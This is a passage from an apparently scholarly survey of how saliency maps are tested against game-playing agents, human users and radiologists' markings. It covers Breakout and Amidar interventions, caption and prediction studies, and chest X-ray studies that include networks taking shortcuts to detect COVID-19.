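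Atrey and colleagues tested the prediction about the map. In the original frame, the tunnel was bright. When they shifted the bricks to the left, the tunnel became less salient, and when they shifted them to the right, it became more salient. The paddle was on the right, so they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The pattern also did not hold when they reflected the whole scene. The tunnel's brightness therefore depended partly on where it was on the screen. This small set of maps shows that the story fails for some tunnels, but it does not show that the agent never aims at one.

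Tosch and colleagues had already tested the behaviour directly, with an agent trained by another method, PPO. For each brick, they removed the rest of its column, so that one hit would complete a tunnel, and measured how long the agent took to hit that brick. An agent that aimed at tunnels should have done about equally well on the left and right. This agent was quick in one column near the centre, somewhat slower in the next column and for a few bricks at the upper left, and took about equally long to hit the rest. The researchers also saw it send the ball to predictable places during play, however the bricks were arranged. For this agent at least, a habit of hitting certain places explains the results better than a general ability to aim at tunnels.

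### Changing the score

In Amidar, which is similar to Pac-Man, the player travels through a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. All four changes made the agent play worse to some degree, usually because it died earlier, but the saliency of the score over time hardly changed.

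They then correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency:

| Displayed score | Object maps | Blur-based maps | Gradient maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even the highest of these correlations, 0.286, means one change accounts for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the other. According to the paper's text, all but one of the correlations for object maps are statistically insignificant, but in its table only the correlation for the fixed score is insignificant. The correlations are still weak, and the method may have inflated them because the researchers set saliency to zero after the agent died, so an early death lowered both saliency and reward.

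Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, because similar maps accompanied better and worse play. But the experiment also partly supports the maps. They highlighted the score, and changing only the score affected how the agent played, so the agent did depend on those pixels. The maps could not show how the agent used the score. Amidar's enemies move in fixed loops, so the score may have served as a rough clock that told the agent which memorised move came next.

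### Moving the enemies

In the maps, enemies also seemed to become brighter as they approached the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured the distance and saliency of five enemies over 1,000 frames, then moved the enemies closer or farther away and measured again. In the table, a negative correlation means that nearer enemies were brighter.

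| Enemy | Object maps, ordinary play | Object maps, enemy moved | Blur-based maps, ordinary play | Blur-based maps, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The figure of −0.298 is probably a misprint for about −0.03, which would match the p-value of 0.35 given with it.)

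For object maps, the impression was mostly wrong even in ordinary play. The paper reports the same for the blur-based maps, but its figures show a modest correlation for all five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies, this correlation nearly disappeared, leaving only a weak effect for enemy 1. For the gradient maps, moving the enemies had no effect. The blur-based maps show why an intervention is necessary. Nearer enemies tended to be brighter during play, but apparently not because they were nearer. Distance and brightness may both have depended on something else, such as the part of the maze or the stage of the game.

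The interventions have a weakness too, because an altered frame may be out of distribution for the agent even though it looks natural. An agent trained on enemies that always follow the same loops may never have seen an enemy in the new position at that point in the game.

### When the agent's concepts are not ours

Atrey and colleagues studied only two games and one type of agent, and they chose behaviours that were popular or looked interesting, so their study can't show how often causal stories read from saliency maps are false. They also say that repeated interventions would not work well on agents with a memory, such as those of Greydanus and colleagues.

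A more basic difficulty is that the agent may divide the game up differently from people. Suppose a network has learned to respond to a gap in the upper left when the ball is coming from the right. A person would call the gap a tunnel on either side, but moving it to the other side would remove the feature the network responds to. A faithful map would then change, as the maps in the experiment did. The result therefore counts against the claim that the agent has learned the human concept of a tunnel, but it doesn't show that the map misrepresents the network. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour and form hypotheses about it, not to explain it.

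### Later tests on game-playing agents

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five saliency methods on DQNs for four Atari games. When they randomised the output layer, which determines the action, the blur-based maps changed much less than the occlusion maps. Replacing the blur with black spots made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action fixed most of the problem. This fits the formula's weakness of adding up changes across all actions.

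They also found that the maps can mix up pixels that affect how the agent values its situation with pixels that affect its choice of action. For each action, a DQN estimates the future reward, which depends on how good both the situation and the action are. If altering some pixels lowers the estimates for two actions from 50 and 52 to 40 and 42, the agent values the situation less but still chooses the second action. In an insertion test that started from a black screen, occlusion was generally better than SARFA, a method designed for agents, at finding pixels that affected the value of the situation, but SARFA was best at finding those that affected the choice of action. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues inspected highlighted the score, while all the other methods regularly did. A highlighted score may therefore often mean that the score affects how the agent values its situation,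 even if it doesn't affect the next move. No method did well in every version of the test. When random noise replaced the black screen, random maps initially beat every method at finding pixels that affected the choice of action in two of the games.

Pong, a simple table tennis game, provides another example of sensible-looking maps. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained an agent whose maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. When they made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agent could no longer even catch the ball. The opponent's program makes its paddle follow the ball, so the agent had learned to work out the ball's height from that paddle. The maps correctly showed that the paddle mattered, but they could not show that the agent was using it as a substitute for the ball.

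*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which agents' maps became more like human patterns of attention as training progressed. The Pong example shows why this resemblance is evidence that the maps are plausible, but not that the agents use a humanlike strategy.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) argues that only changing the game can expose such shortcuts. The researchers altered 15 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for example by stopping the cars on a road a chicken has to cross. People who had practised the originals did better on 13 of the altered games. Most agents did much worse, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

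Maps can still help predict which changes to the game will harm an agent's play. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) added up saliency over whole objects in Breakout for ten agents of each of four types. By the end of training, the bricks received about 60 per cent of the total in DQNs and a related type, but only about 20 per cent in A2C and PPO agents. Changing the colour of the bricks ruined the play of the first two types but barely affected the others. Changing the score display and the wall, which received little saliency, had no measurable effect on any of them. This is good evidence that the totals reflected a real dependence on the objects, although the types differ in other ways that could also affect how well they handle new colours.

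The tunnel story began with a DQN, but Atrey and colleagues tested an A2C agent and Tosch and colleagues a PPO agent. Both types seem to depend much less on the bricks than a DQN does, so these results leave open whether a DQN aims at tunnels. Recolouring the bricks doesn't settle the question either, because it left every tunnel in place.

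## Taxis with captions: whether people can tell from a map which concept a network used

To test the story about tunnels in Breakout, researchers had to rewrite a video game. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, set a much easier problem. Their networks had two obvious things to rely on, the object in a photograph and a word printed below it. Fifty people looked at saliency maps and judged which of the two mattered more to the network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. (This is a different Kim from the one who led the study of letters and boxes.)

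### Four networks and a printed word

The pictures showed taxis, zebras or cucumbers, each with a caption at the bottom. In one version of the dataset, the caption always named the object, so every picture of a taxi was captioned "cab". In the others, a random word such as "rabbit" sometimes replaced the correct one, and the probability of this was called the noise level. Kim and colleagues trained four networks, each on a version with a different noise level.

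The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it relied on. A network that needed the word should do badly on these, and one that used the object should do about as well as before. By this test, all four networks recognised taxis mainly from the picture, even when the captions in training had always been right. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions was higher in networks trained on noisier captions, so the networks trained on reliable captions had depended more on the word.

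The researchers tested people on maps from the networks with 0 and 100 per cent noise, drawn with integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant saw maps from only one network, in six rounds, one for each combination of class and method. In each round they looked at four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were from 1 to 10, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

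If fifty people guessed by coin toss in six rounds each, between 44 and 56 per cent of their 300 answers would be right about 19 times in 20, so a result of 52 per cent is no evidence of skill. In more than half of the 12 combinations of class, network and method, the two ratings did not differ significantly or people favoured the wrong concept. Whenever one method led people to the right concept, the other did not. People were also about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so they could not have used their confidence to spot their mistakes.

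For taxis, people who saw maps of the network trained on perfect captions thought that the caption mattered more than the taxi. This may be less of a mistake than it seems, because a network that can recognise a taxi without a caption may still use the caption when there is one, just as either pixel was enough in the two-pixel example. The test without captions shows that the picture was sufficient, but not that the word had no effect. Printing "cucumber" on a taxi and seeing which class the network chose would test this more directly. The network trained on random captions avoids this problem, because its captions contained no information about the class. Even for that network, people saw no clear difference in importance between the taxi and the caption.

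When people answered wrongly, the experiment can't show whether the map was wrong or they misread an accurate one. The maps may be wrong because printed letters have sharp edges, and Clark and colleagues found that watermarks got high scores whether or not they were a clue to the class. An accurate map could also be hard to read because the caption is much smaller than the taxi. Suppose the caption covers 500 pixels with a score of 4 each, and the taxi covers 10,000 pixels with a score of 0.5 each. The taxi has the higher total score, 5,000 compared with 2,000, but each caption pixel is eight times as bright.

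The study also tested only two saliency methods and two noise levels, and its participants were crowd workers rather than engineers. The paper also introduced TCAV, whose concept scores agreed well with the results of the test without captions. But participants saw only saliency maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better with TCAV scores.

### Several concepts in the same pixels

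The caption and the taxi were in different places, so a faithful map could in principle have shown which one the network used. A map can't separate a taxi's colour from its shape this way, because both belong to the same pixels.

Suppose two networks each compute two scores from the part of the picture that contains the vehicle, one for how yellow it is and one for how car-shaped it is. The first network's logit for "taxi" is four times its yellowness score, and the second's is four times its car-shape score.

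| Picture | Network that uses colour | Network that uses shape |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow taxi | 4 | 4 |
| The same picture with a grey square covering the taxi | 0 | 0 |
| Black taxi | 0 | 4 |
| Banana | 4 | 0 |

Occlusion gives the yellow taxi a score of 4 for both networks. Both maps are faithful, and they are identical. To tell the networks apart, someone has to change the colour without changing the shape, or find pictures that differ only in colour or only in shape.

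The same problem can arise between two classes in a single network. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a dog with two essentially identical maps, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The husky map might seem a reasonable explanation on its own, but nobody would accept the same map as a reason for calling the dog a flute. Rudin criticises researchers for showing maps only for the correct class, because if the maps for every class are alike, the correct class's map will look just as convincing when the network is always wrong.

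Maps for two classes may match because the method barely depends on the class, as with guided backpropagation. But faithful maps can match too. The same pixels might raise the logit for "husky" because of their furry texture and the logit for "flute" because of a long bright edge. They could even have opposite effects on the two logits. If a pixel $x$ adds $3x$ to one and subtracts $3x$ from the other, a gradient map without signs gives it a score of 3 for both classes. Rudin's example doesn't show which explanation applies, or how common such matches are. In the photograph of a dog and a cat that Selvaraju and colleagues used, Grad-CAM's maps for the two animals were clearly different, but the animals were also in different places.

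Rudin does think saliency maps are useful for finding what a classifier ignores. If a faithful map is dark over a bird's beak, the network didn't use the beak's colour, shape or texture. For important decisions, Rudin prefers to build models that people can follow in the first place.

### Predicting a network's answers

People who have worked out which concept a network uses should be able to predict what it will do with new pictures. Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) with 64 people who had a technical background. The network labelled objects in photographs from PASCAL VOC, the collection that contained the tagged horses. Participants predicted whether it would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 new photographs. For each one, they could study 12 similar photographs with the network's answers: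 six correct detections, three misses and three false alarms. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps for these examples, but not for the new photograph.

With maps, people correctly predicted 60.7 per cent of the network's answers, compared with 55.1 per cent without (p = 0.045), a gain of less than one photograph out of 14. The network was right on only six of the 14, so someone who always predicted a mistake would have scored 57 per cent. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they expected the network to be right about two-thirds of the time. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4 per cent of its correct detections, but only 46.9 per cent of its false alarms and 36.7 per cent of its misses.

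The maps had a larger effect on what people believed about the network. Participants listed the features they thought it responded to. Among people who saw maps, 84 per cent of the features listed had a definite location on or near the animal, such as ears, legs or a saddle, compared with 55 per cent among people who didn't. Those without maps more often mentioned general properties such as colour or the background. Alqaraawi and colleagues worry that maps may distract people from properties like contrast and lighting, which can affect the output but can't be located in particular pixels. The study didn't establish which features the network used, so it can't show whose lists were more accurate.

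*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, the study that repeated the husky and wolf task, gave two further tasks to a total of 1,150 people recruited online. In one, a network distinguished two families of leaves that people can't tell apart by shape. In the other, a network classified foxes as kit foxes or red foxes and often confused the two. Participants studied 15 pictures in three rounds of five, with the network's answers and one type of map. After each round, they predicted its answers to seven new pictures without maps. Unlike the students in the original wolf study, each person saw only one version of the task.

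The table shows how accurate people were with each type of map, relative to people without maps. A score of 1 means no difference.

| Map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
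| Eye-catching regions, computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The improvement was statistically significant for the leaves with the gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, but no method helped with the foxes. The paper's explanation is that maps show people where to look without showing which feature to look for. The snow was separate from the wolf, so its location was a strong hint. When a fox's ear is bright on the map, people can't tell whether the network responded to a pointed tip or a broad base, and both kinds of fox have ears.

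To test this idea, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using a computer measure that approximates human judgments. The more alike the regions were, the less the maps helped, and the foxes' regions were very similar. This supports the idea, but there were only three tasks, and they differed in other ways. In both the husky task and the fox task, the network was wrong about half of the pictures shown. The husky network's mistakes followed a simple rule about snow, but the fox network's may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 pictures, whatever explanation they saw.

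The researchers also checked whether the methods that did best on a deletion test were the most useful to people. If anything, they tended to be slightly less useful. This might mean that more faithful maps don't help people, but deletion scores are a doubtful measure of faithfulness, so the result is hard to interpret.

### Maps that are correct by design

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided that difficulty in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by simulating the classifier and deciding in advance how accurate its explanations would be. They showed their 200 participants curves instead of pictures, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each curve rose and fell at random, with an extra peak or valley added to one short stretch. The simulated classifier answered "A" for a peak and "B" for a valley. Colours on the curve worked much like a saliency map. For one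 group they marked the stretch that decided the answer, and for the others the researchers shifted them so that they overlapped it only partly.

Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the classifier's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Afterwards they described the pattern they thought the classifier used.

| Overlap with the right stretch | Correct predictions | People who described the right pattern |
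|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were significantly worse at 70 and 55 per cent overlap than at 100, so correct explanations helped. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations, only about a quarter of people described the right pattern. The colours showed where the deciding stretch was, but people had to work out for themselves that its direction, up or down, was what mattered.

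Some people also predicted the classifier well but could not say what it used. With perfect explanations, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 predictions right. Twelve of them described the right pattern, nine described a wrong one and two reported none. Some may have understood the rule but struggled to put it into words. People were also unreliable judges of their own understanding. In the group with the least accurate explanations, predictions were close to chance, but 37 per cent of people agreed that they understood how the classifier worked. Baer and colleagues did not test a group without explanations, and people may find it easier to guess the concept in a photograph than in an abstract curve.

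An earlier study, *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (Im, Andreas and Zhou, 2023), asked 43 people with experience of machine learning which of two programs for detecting trains and buses was more likely to be right about a given photograph. One program had learned from mislabelled pictures of cars, vans and trucks. Some participants saw artificial maps designed to reveal the answer. Those who had these maps throughout chose correctly 75.6 per cent of the time, compared with 67.8 per cent for people without maps. The difference was not statistically significant, but each group had only about six people, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

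The participants' comments suggest that maps can do harm by distracting people from simple patterns. In a second task, they predicted whether blurring part of a photograph would change a program's answer. When the program had found no train or bus, blurring made no difference. Five of the six people without maps mentioned this pattern, but only three of the 24 who had seen SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps did. One person with Grad-CAM maps wrote instead that the program "looks for streaks of similar colour that form a pattern".

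### Deciding whether to believe an answer

Users often care more about whether a network's answer is right than about how the network works. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 people without special training to accept or reject a network's label for a photograph. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map or a map from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that best supports the label. Others saw a map from a program that finds prominent objects without using the classifier, or the three training pictures of the predicted class most similar to the photograph according to the network.

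The photographs came from ImageNet in general or from its 120 dog breeds. In each set, the network had classified a third correctly and a third incorrectly, and the researchers had subtly altered the remaining third to make it fail. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
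| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of prominent objects, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that explanations made people less accurate on dogs. Extremal perturbation and the similar pictures did, but the small drop with Grad-CAM was not significant. Rejecting every label would have been right about two-thirds of the time on dogs, and every group did worse than that.

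Grad-CAM did no better than the map of prominent objects, which was made without the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues estimated the results for an ordinary mix of unaltered ImageNet photographs, maps seemed to help, raising accuracy from 84.8 per cent with confidence alone to as much as 88.8 per cent. But the map of prominent objects also improved accuracy, so much of the benefit may have come from pointing out the main object rather than from showing what the network used. Maps that agreed better with hand-drawn boxes around the object were hardly more helpful, with correlations between agreement and people's accuracy ranging from −0.12 to 0.22.

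*HIVE* (2021) reports similar problems from studies with nearly 1,000 participants. It tested Grad-CAM and three types of image model with built-in explanations. The explanations led people to trust the models' predictions even when the predictions were wrong. They also didn't differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which were right. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to give vague ideas fine-grained numerical ratings, which people do inconsistently. Its other objections concern models that compare parts of a picture with learned examples, so they don't affect the results for Grad-CAM.

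### Sixty-eight studies of users

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 studies of how saliency maps affect people's performance. Of the 47 that included a condition without explanations, 55 per cent found a benefit, 30 per cent found harm and 70 per cent found no effect. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many studies found different effects under different conditions. A study that found a small benefit in one condition counts the same as one that found a large benefit in every condition.

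The usefulness of the maps depended heavily on the task and surprisingly little on the attribution method. Maps were most consistently useful for finding biases and shortcuts, where the important question is which part of the picture the network relies on. They didn't help people understand why a network confused classes that look alike. This is what one would expect if maps show where the relevant part of a picture is but not what about it matters, although the evidence on similar classes comes from only three publications, including the fox study. The caption experiment is an exception, as Müller also notes, because people misjudged the caption's importance even though it had a clear location.

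Maps rarely helped people who had to classify pictures themselves, whether the pictures showed everyday objects or similar species of bird. But in two studies, people who saw maps while learning to distinguish similar classes did better on a later test.

Müller also reports that adding information about concepts to a map made it more useful in every study that tried this. One of the studies cited is the caption experiment, but its participants saw only ordinary saliency maps. In about half of the publications in the review, the user study evaluated the researchers' own new technique, which may have made favourable results for such additions more likely.

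## Chest X-rays: saliency maps compared with radiologists' markings

Radiologists have standard names for what they look for in a chest X-ray, such as a pleural effusion (fluid around a lung) or a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and they can outline most of these findings on the image. Researchers can therefore measure how closely a saliency map matches a concept that radiologists already use. But an outline shows where the disease is, not what a network used to detect it, so a map that closely matches the outline is plausible but not necessarily faithful.

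### Overlap and hit rate

Researchers at Stanford University compared saliency maps with radiologists' markings in detail and released part of the data as CheXlocalize. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding in a test set of 668 X-rays, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. The networks had learned only from labels for whole X-rays. The researchers drew maps with seven methods: Grad-CAM, two related methods (Grad-CAM++ and Eigen-CAM), integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and occlusion.

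To compare a map with an outline, the researchers used a standard rule to divide the map into highlighted and dark pixels. If $M$ is the highlighted area and $R$ the area inside the outline, their overlap, called intersection over union, is

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap R|}{|M \cup R|}$$

Suppose the outline contains 100 pixels, the map highlights 150, and 50 pixels belong to both. Together they cover 100 + 150 − 50 = 200 pixels, so the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25. The hit rate, a more lenient measure, is the share of X-rays in which the map's brightest pixel falls inside the outline, so the map in this example could still count as a hit.

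Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 24 per cent lower than the benchmark radiologists' and its hit rate 29 per cent lower. The gap was largest for lung lesions, at 76 per cent for IoU and 66 per cent for hit rate. Grad-CAM also did badly on support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers. The network detected these very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the map's brightest pixel fell on a device in only 35.5 per cent of cases.

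Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the benchmark radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (fluid or other material filling part of the lung). For consolidation, its IoU was more than twice as high. This is probably due more to variation in the radiologists' outlines than to the quality of the maps, because radiologists use their own judgement about where a hazy area ends. Even for enlarged hearts, their best finding, the benchmark radiologists' IoU was only 0.72. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly better than theirs for any finding.

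The researchers averaged the maps over many trained networks. IoU was lower for all ten findings when they used a single network.

### Small findings and confident networks

Saliency maps matched the radiologists' outlines better when a finding was large and compact. In a simple linear analysis, IoU rose by 0.57 from the smallest examples of a finding to the largest, and fell by 0.43 from the least elongated to the most elongated.

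Part of the effect of size comes from Grad-CAM's coarse grid and the way IoU is calculated. Grad-CAM stretches a grid of 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell is about 143 pixels across. A map that always highlighted a square of 20 by 20 units, perfectly centred on the finding, would have an IoU of 320/400 = 0.8 for a finding of 20 by 16 units, but only 25/400, or about 0.06, for one of 5 by 5 units. However, small findings also had lower hit rates, so oversized highlights can't be the only problem.

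IoU also rose with the network's confidence for every finding, and the Stanford researchers suggest that maps may be safer to use when a network is very confident, but the evidence is weak. The rank correlation over all findings was only 0.285, and the analysis treated a map as empty whenever the network's probability fell below a cut-off, which by itself produces part of the correlation. The analysis of hit rates did not do this and found a correlation for only four of the ten findings.

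### What a good or bad match can mean

A low IoU has at least two possible causes. The map may misrepresent a network that uses the right part of the X-ray, or it may correctly show that the network uses something else. The Stanford researchers say their results can't distinguish between these two. The match can also vary between networks. In *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* (2024), which covers diagnosing drowning from post-mortem CT scans, the median IoU with human markings was 0.48 for one network, 0.34 for another and 0.14 for a third. The third network's maps covered everything people had marked, but about 86 per cent of what the maps highlighted was irrelevant.

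High agreement is just as hard to interpret, because a picture made without using the network or the patient's X-ray can achieve it. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) made such a picture in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* by averaging all the markings in their training and validation data. They used the same picture for every patient and compared it with eight saliency methods.

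Their score combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the marking, and recall is the share of the marking that the map highlights. Lowering the cut-off for highlighting usually raises recall and lowers precision. The area under the precision-recall curve is 1 for a perfect map.

| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst saliency method (a smoothed version of integrated gradients) | 0.024 | 0.160 |
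| Average of earlier markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best saliency method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained on markings | 0.404 | 0.596 |

Only XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over regions of the image, did significantly better than the average marking. Pneumonia tends to appear in similar places in different patients, so a map can score well just by highlighting the middle of the lungs. SmoothGrad maps matched the pneumonia markings better when the network's weights were random than when they were trained.

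XRAI illustrates the difference between plausibility and faithfulness. Its maps matched the radiologists' markings best, but they changed too little when Arun and colleagues randomised the network's weights. To pass, a map had to change at least as much as it would for a different patient. Guided backpropagation passed, although it had failed earlier versions of the test. Both test results depend on SSIM, the similarity measure that favours noisy maps.

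Developers often rely on this kind of agreement when they present a new model. For *PulmoX-Net* (2026), which classifies chest X-rays, clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and rated their plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5. They found that 95 per cent of the maps at least partly matched the expected region. All 100 maps came from correct classifications, so the review can't show whether the maps look different when the model is wrong.

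Artificial lesions give a more direct check, because researchers know what distinguishes the two classes. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two small dark spots to brain scans and trained a network that detected them with 94 per cent accuracy. Gradient maps and one form of LRP sometimes showed lesions in scans that had none. A radiologist could easily mistake these false lesions for something the network had found.

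### Repeating the training

Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice and compared the maps for the same X-rays. XRAI was the most repeatable method, with an SSIM of 0.64 for pneumothorax and 0.84 for pneumonia. SmoothGrad was the least repeatable, with 0.18 and 0.27. When the second network had a different design, XRAI's scores fell to 0.49 and 0.75.

Networks trained to outline a pneumothorax directly agreed much better, at 0.98. That figure may overstate the agreement, since most of each outline image is blank and blank areas are identical. Different maps can also both be faithful if the two networks rely on different features. Even so, a hospital that switched to an equally accurate version of its software might see a different map for the same X-ray, which would confuse doctors who had taken the first map as a description of the disease.

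### COVID-19 classifiers that used the edges of the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that they lost about half of their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. The training X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from scientific publications and websites, while the others came from a single American hospital, so the networks could use any difference between the sources as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

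To find out which differences the networks used, DeGrave and colleagues drew maps with expected gradients. This method averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted places where radiologists don't usually look for COVID-19: the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, the corners of the picture, and the diaphragm.

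The researchers then swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative X-ray and measured the change in the log-odds of COVID-19. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Negative X-ray receives the marker from the positive one | +13.85 | About a million times higher |
| Positive X-ray receives the marker from the negative one | −5.63 | About 280 times lower |
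| Shoulders in a negative X-ray moved to the top corners | +6.57 | About 710 times higher |

No random patch lowered the positive X-ray's score as much as the marker did, and only four of the 1,000 raised the negative X-ray's score more than the marker did. As in the horse study, researchers used the maps to decide what to test, and the edits confirmed that the networks relied on it. The shoulders became bright in the map only after the researchers moved them to the corners, so the map of the original negative X-ray did not indicate that their position mattered.

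A comparison with radiologists' outlines would have given these maps a low score for highlighting something the networks used. Testing the networks on X-rays from new hospitals would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that, even in data from other hospitals, networks can recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed through the body from front to back. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the new data, a network can use it and still do well on the new data.

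### Texture, symmetry and missing signs

Some shortcuts have no particular location. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports that the positive and negative pictures in COVIDx, a public collection of chest X-rays, differed in sharpness and contrast. A network could use these differences anywhere in the picture. If its map highlighted the lungs, a doctor would probably assume that the network had detected signs of disease there. Real diagnoses raise the same problem as the foxes' ears, because collapsed and fluid-filled lung tissue can both look like a white area in the same place.

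Radiologists also compare the two sides of the chest. Suppose a network's logit is $|l - r|$, where $l$ and $r$ measure how white the left and right lungs are. If $l = 0.8$ and $r = 0.3$, the logit is 0.5. The gradient is 1 for the left lung and −1 for the right, so a map of the gradient's absolute value shows both as equally bright. If whiteness is stored in a single grid with one cell for each lung, Grad-CAM averages the two gradients to zero and its map is blank. Neither map shows that the logit depends on the difference between the lungs, or that two equally white lungs would give a logit of 0.

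In other cases the important sign is something missing. One clue to a pneumothorax is that the normal pattern of lung tissue does not reach the edge of the chest. A map can highlight this empty area, though it could not highlight an absent object in the simulated pictures of letters and boxes. The viewer still has to realise that the emptiness matters. Radiologists also rule out a pleural effusion because they see no sign of fluid. The Stanford researchers list this use of absent signs as a limitation of their comparison, and suggest explanations that show how an X-ray would have to change to get a different diagnosis.

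### Whether maps help clinicians

The best evidence in favour of saliency maps comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. They asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which contained one. All the radiologists saw an AI program's score for each X-ray, and a randomly chosen group also saw saliency maps. Because both groups saw the score, the study isolates the effect of the maps, unlike the husky experiment.

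| | Score alone | Score and map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct AI answers followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and on X-rays without them. The detection rate did not change, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 68 per cent of the X-rays without lesions with only the score, and 77 per cent with the map as well. That would spare some healthy patients a CT scan.

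Senoner and colleagues attribute the benefit to maps helping people follow correct AI answers and overrule wrong ones. They found both effects among factory workers who inspected circuit boards, but the radiologists with maps overruled fewer of the AI's mistakes. The AI's published accuracy implies it was wrong about only five of the 50 X-rays, so this difference may not mean much.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at what happens when the AI is wrong. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 diagnoses suggested by the AI, 70 per cent of which were correct. The diagnoses came with a Grad-CAM map, a written explanation, both or neither. Three radiologists had separately rated how medically accurate each explanation was.

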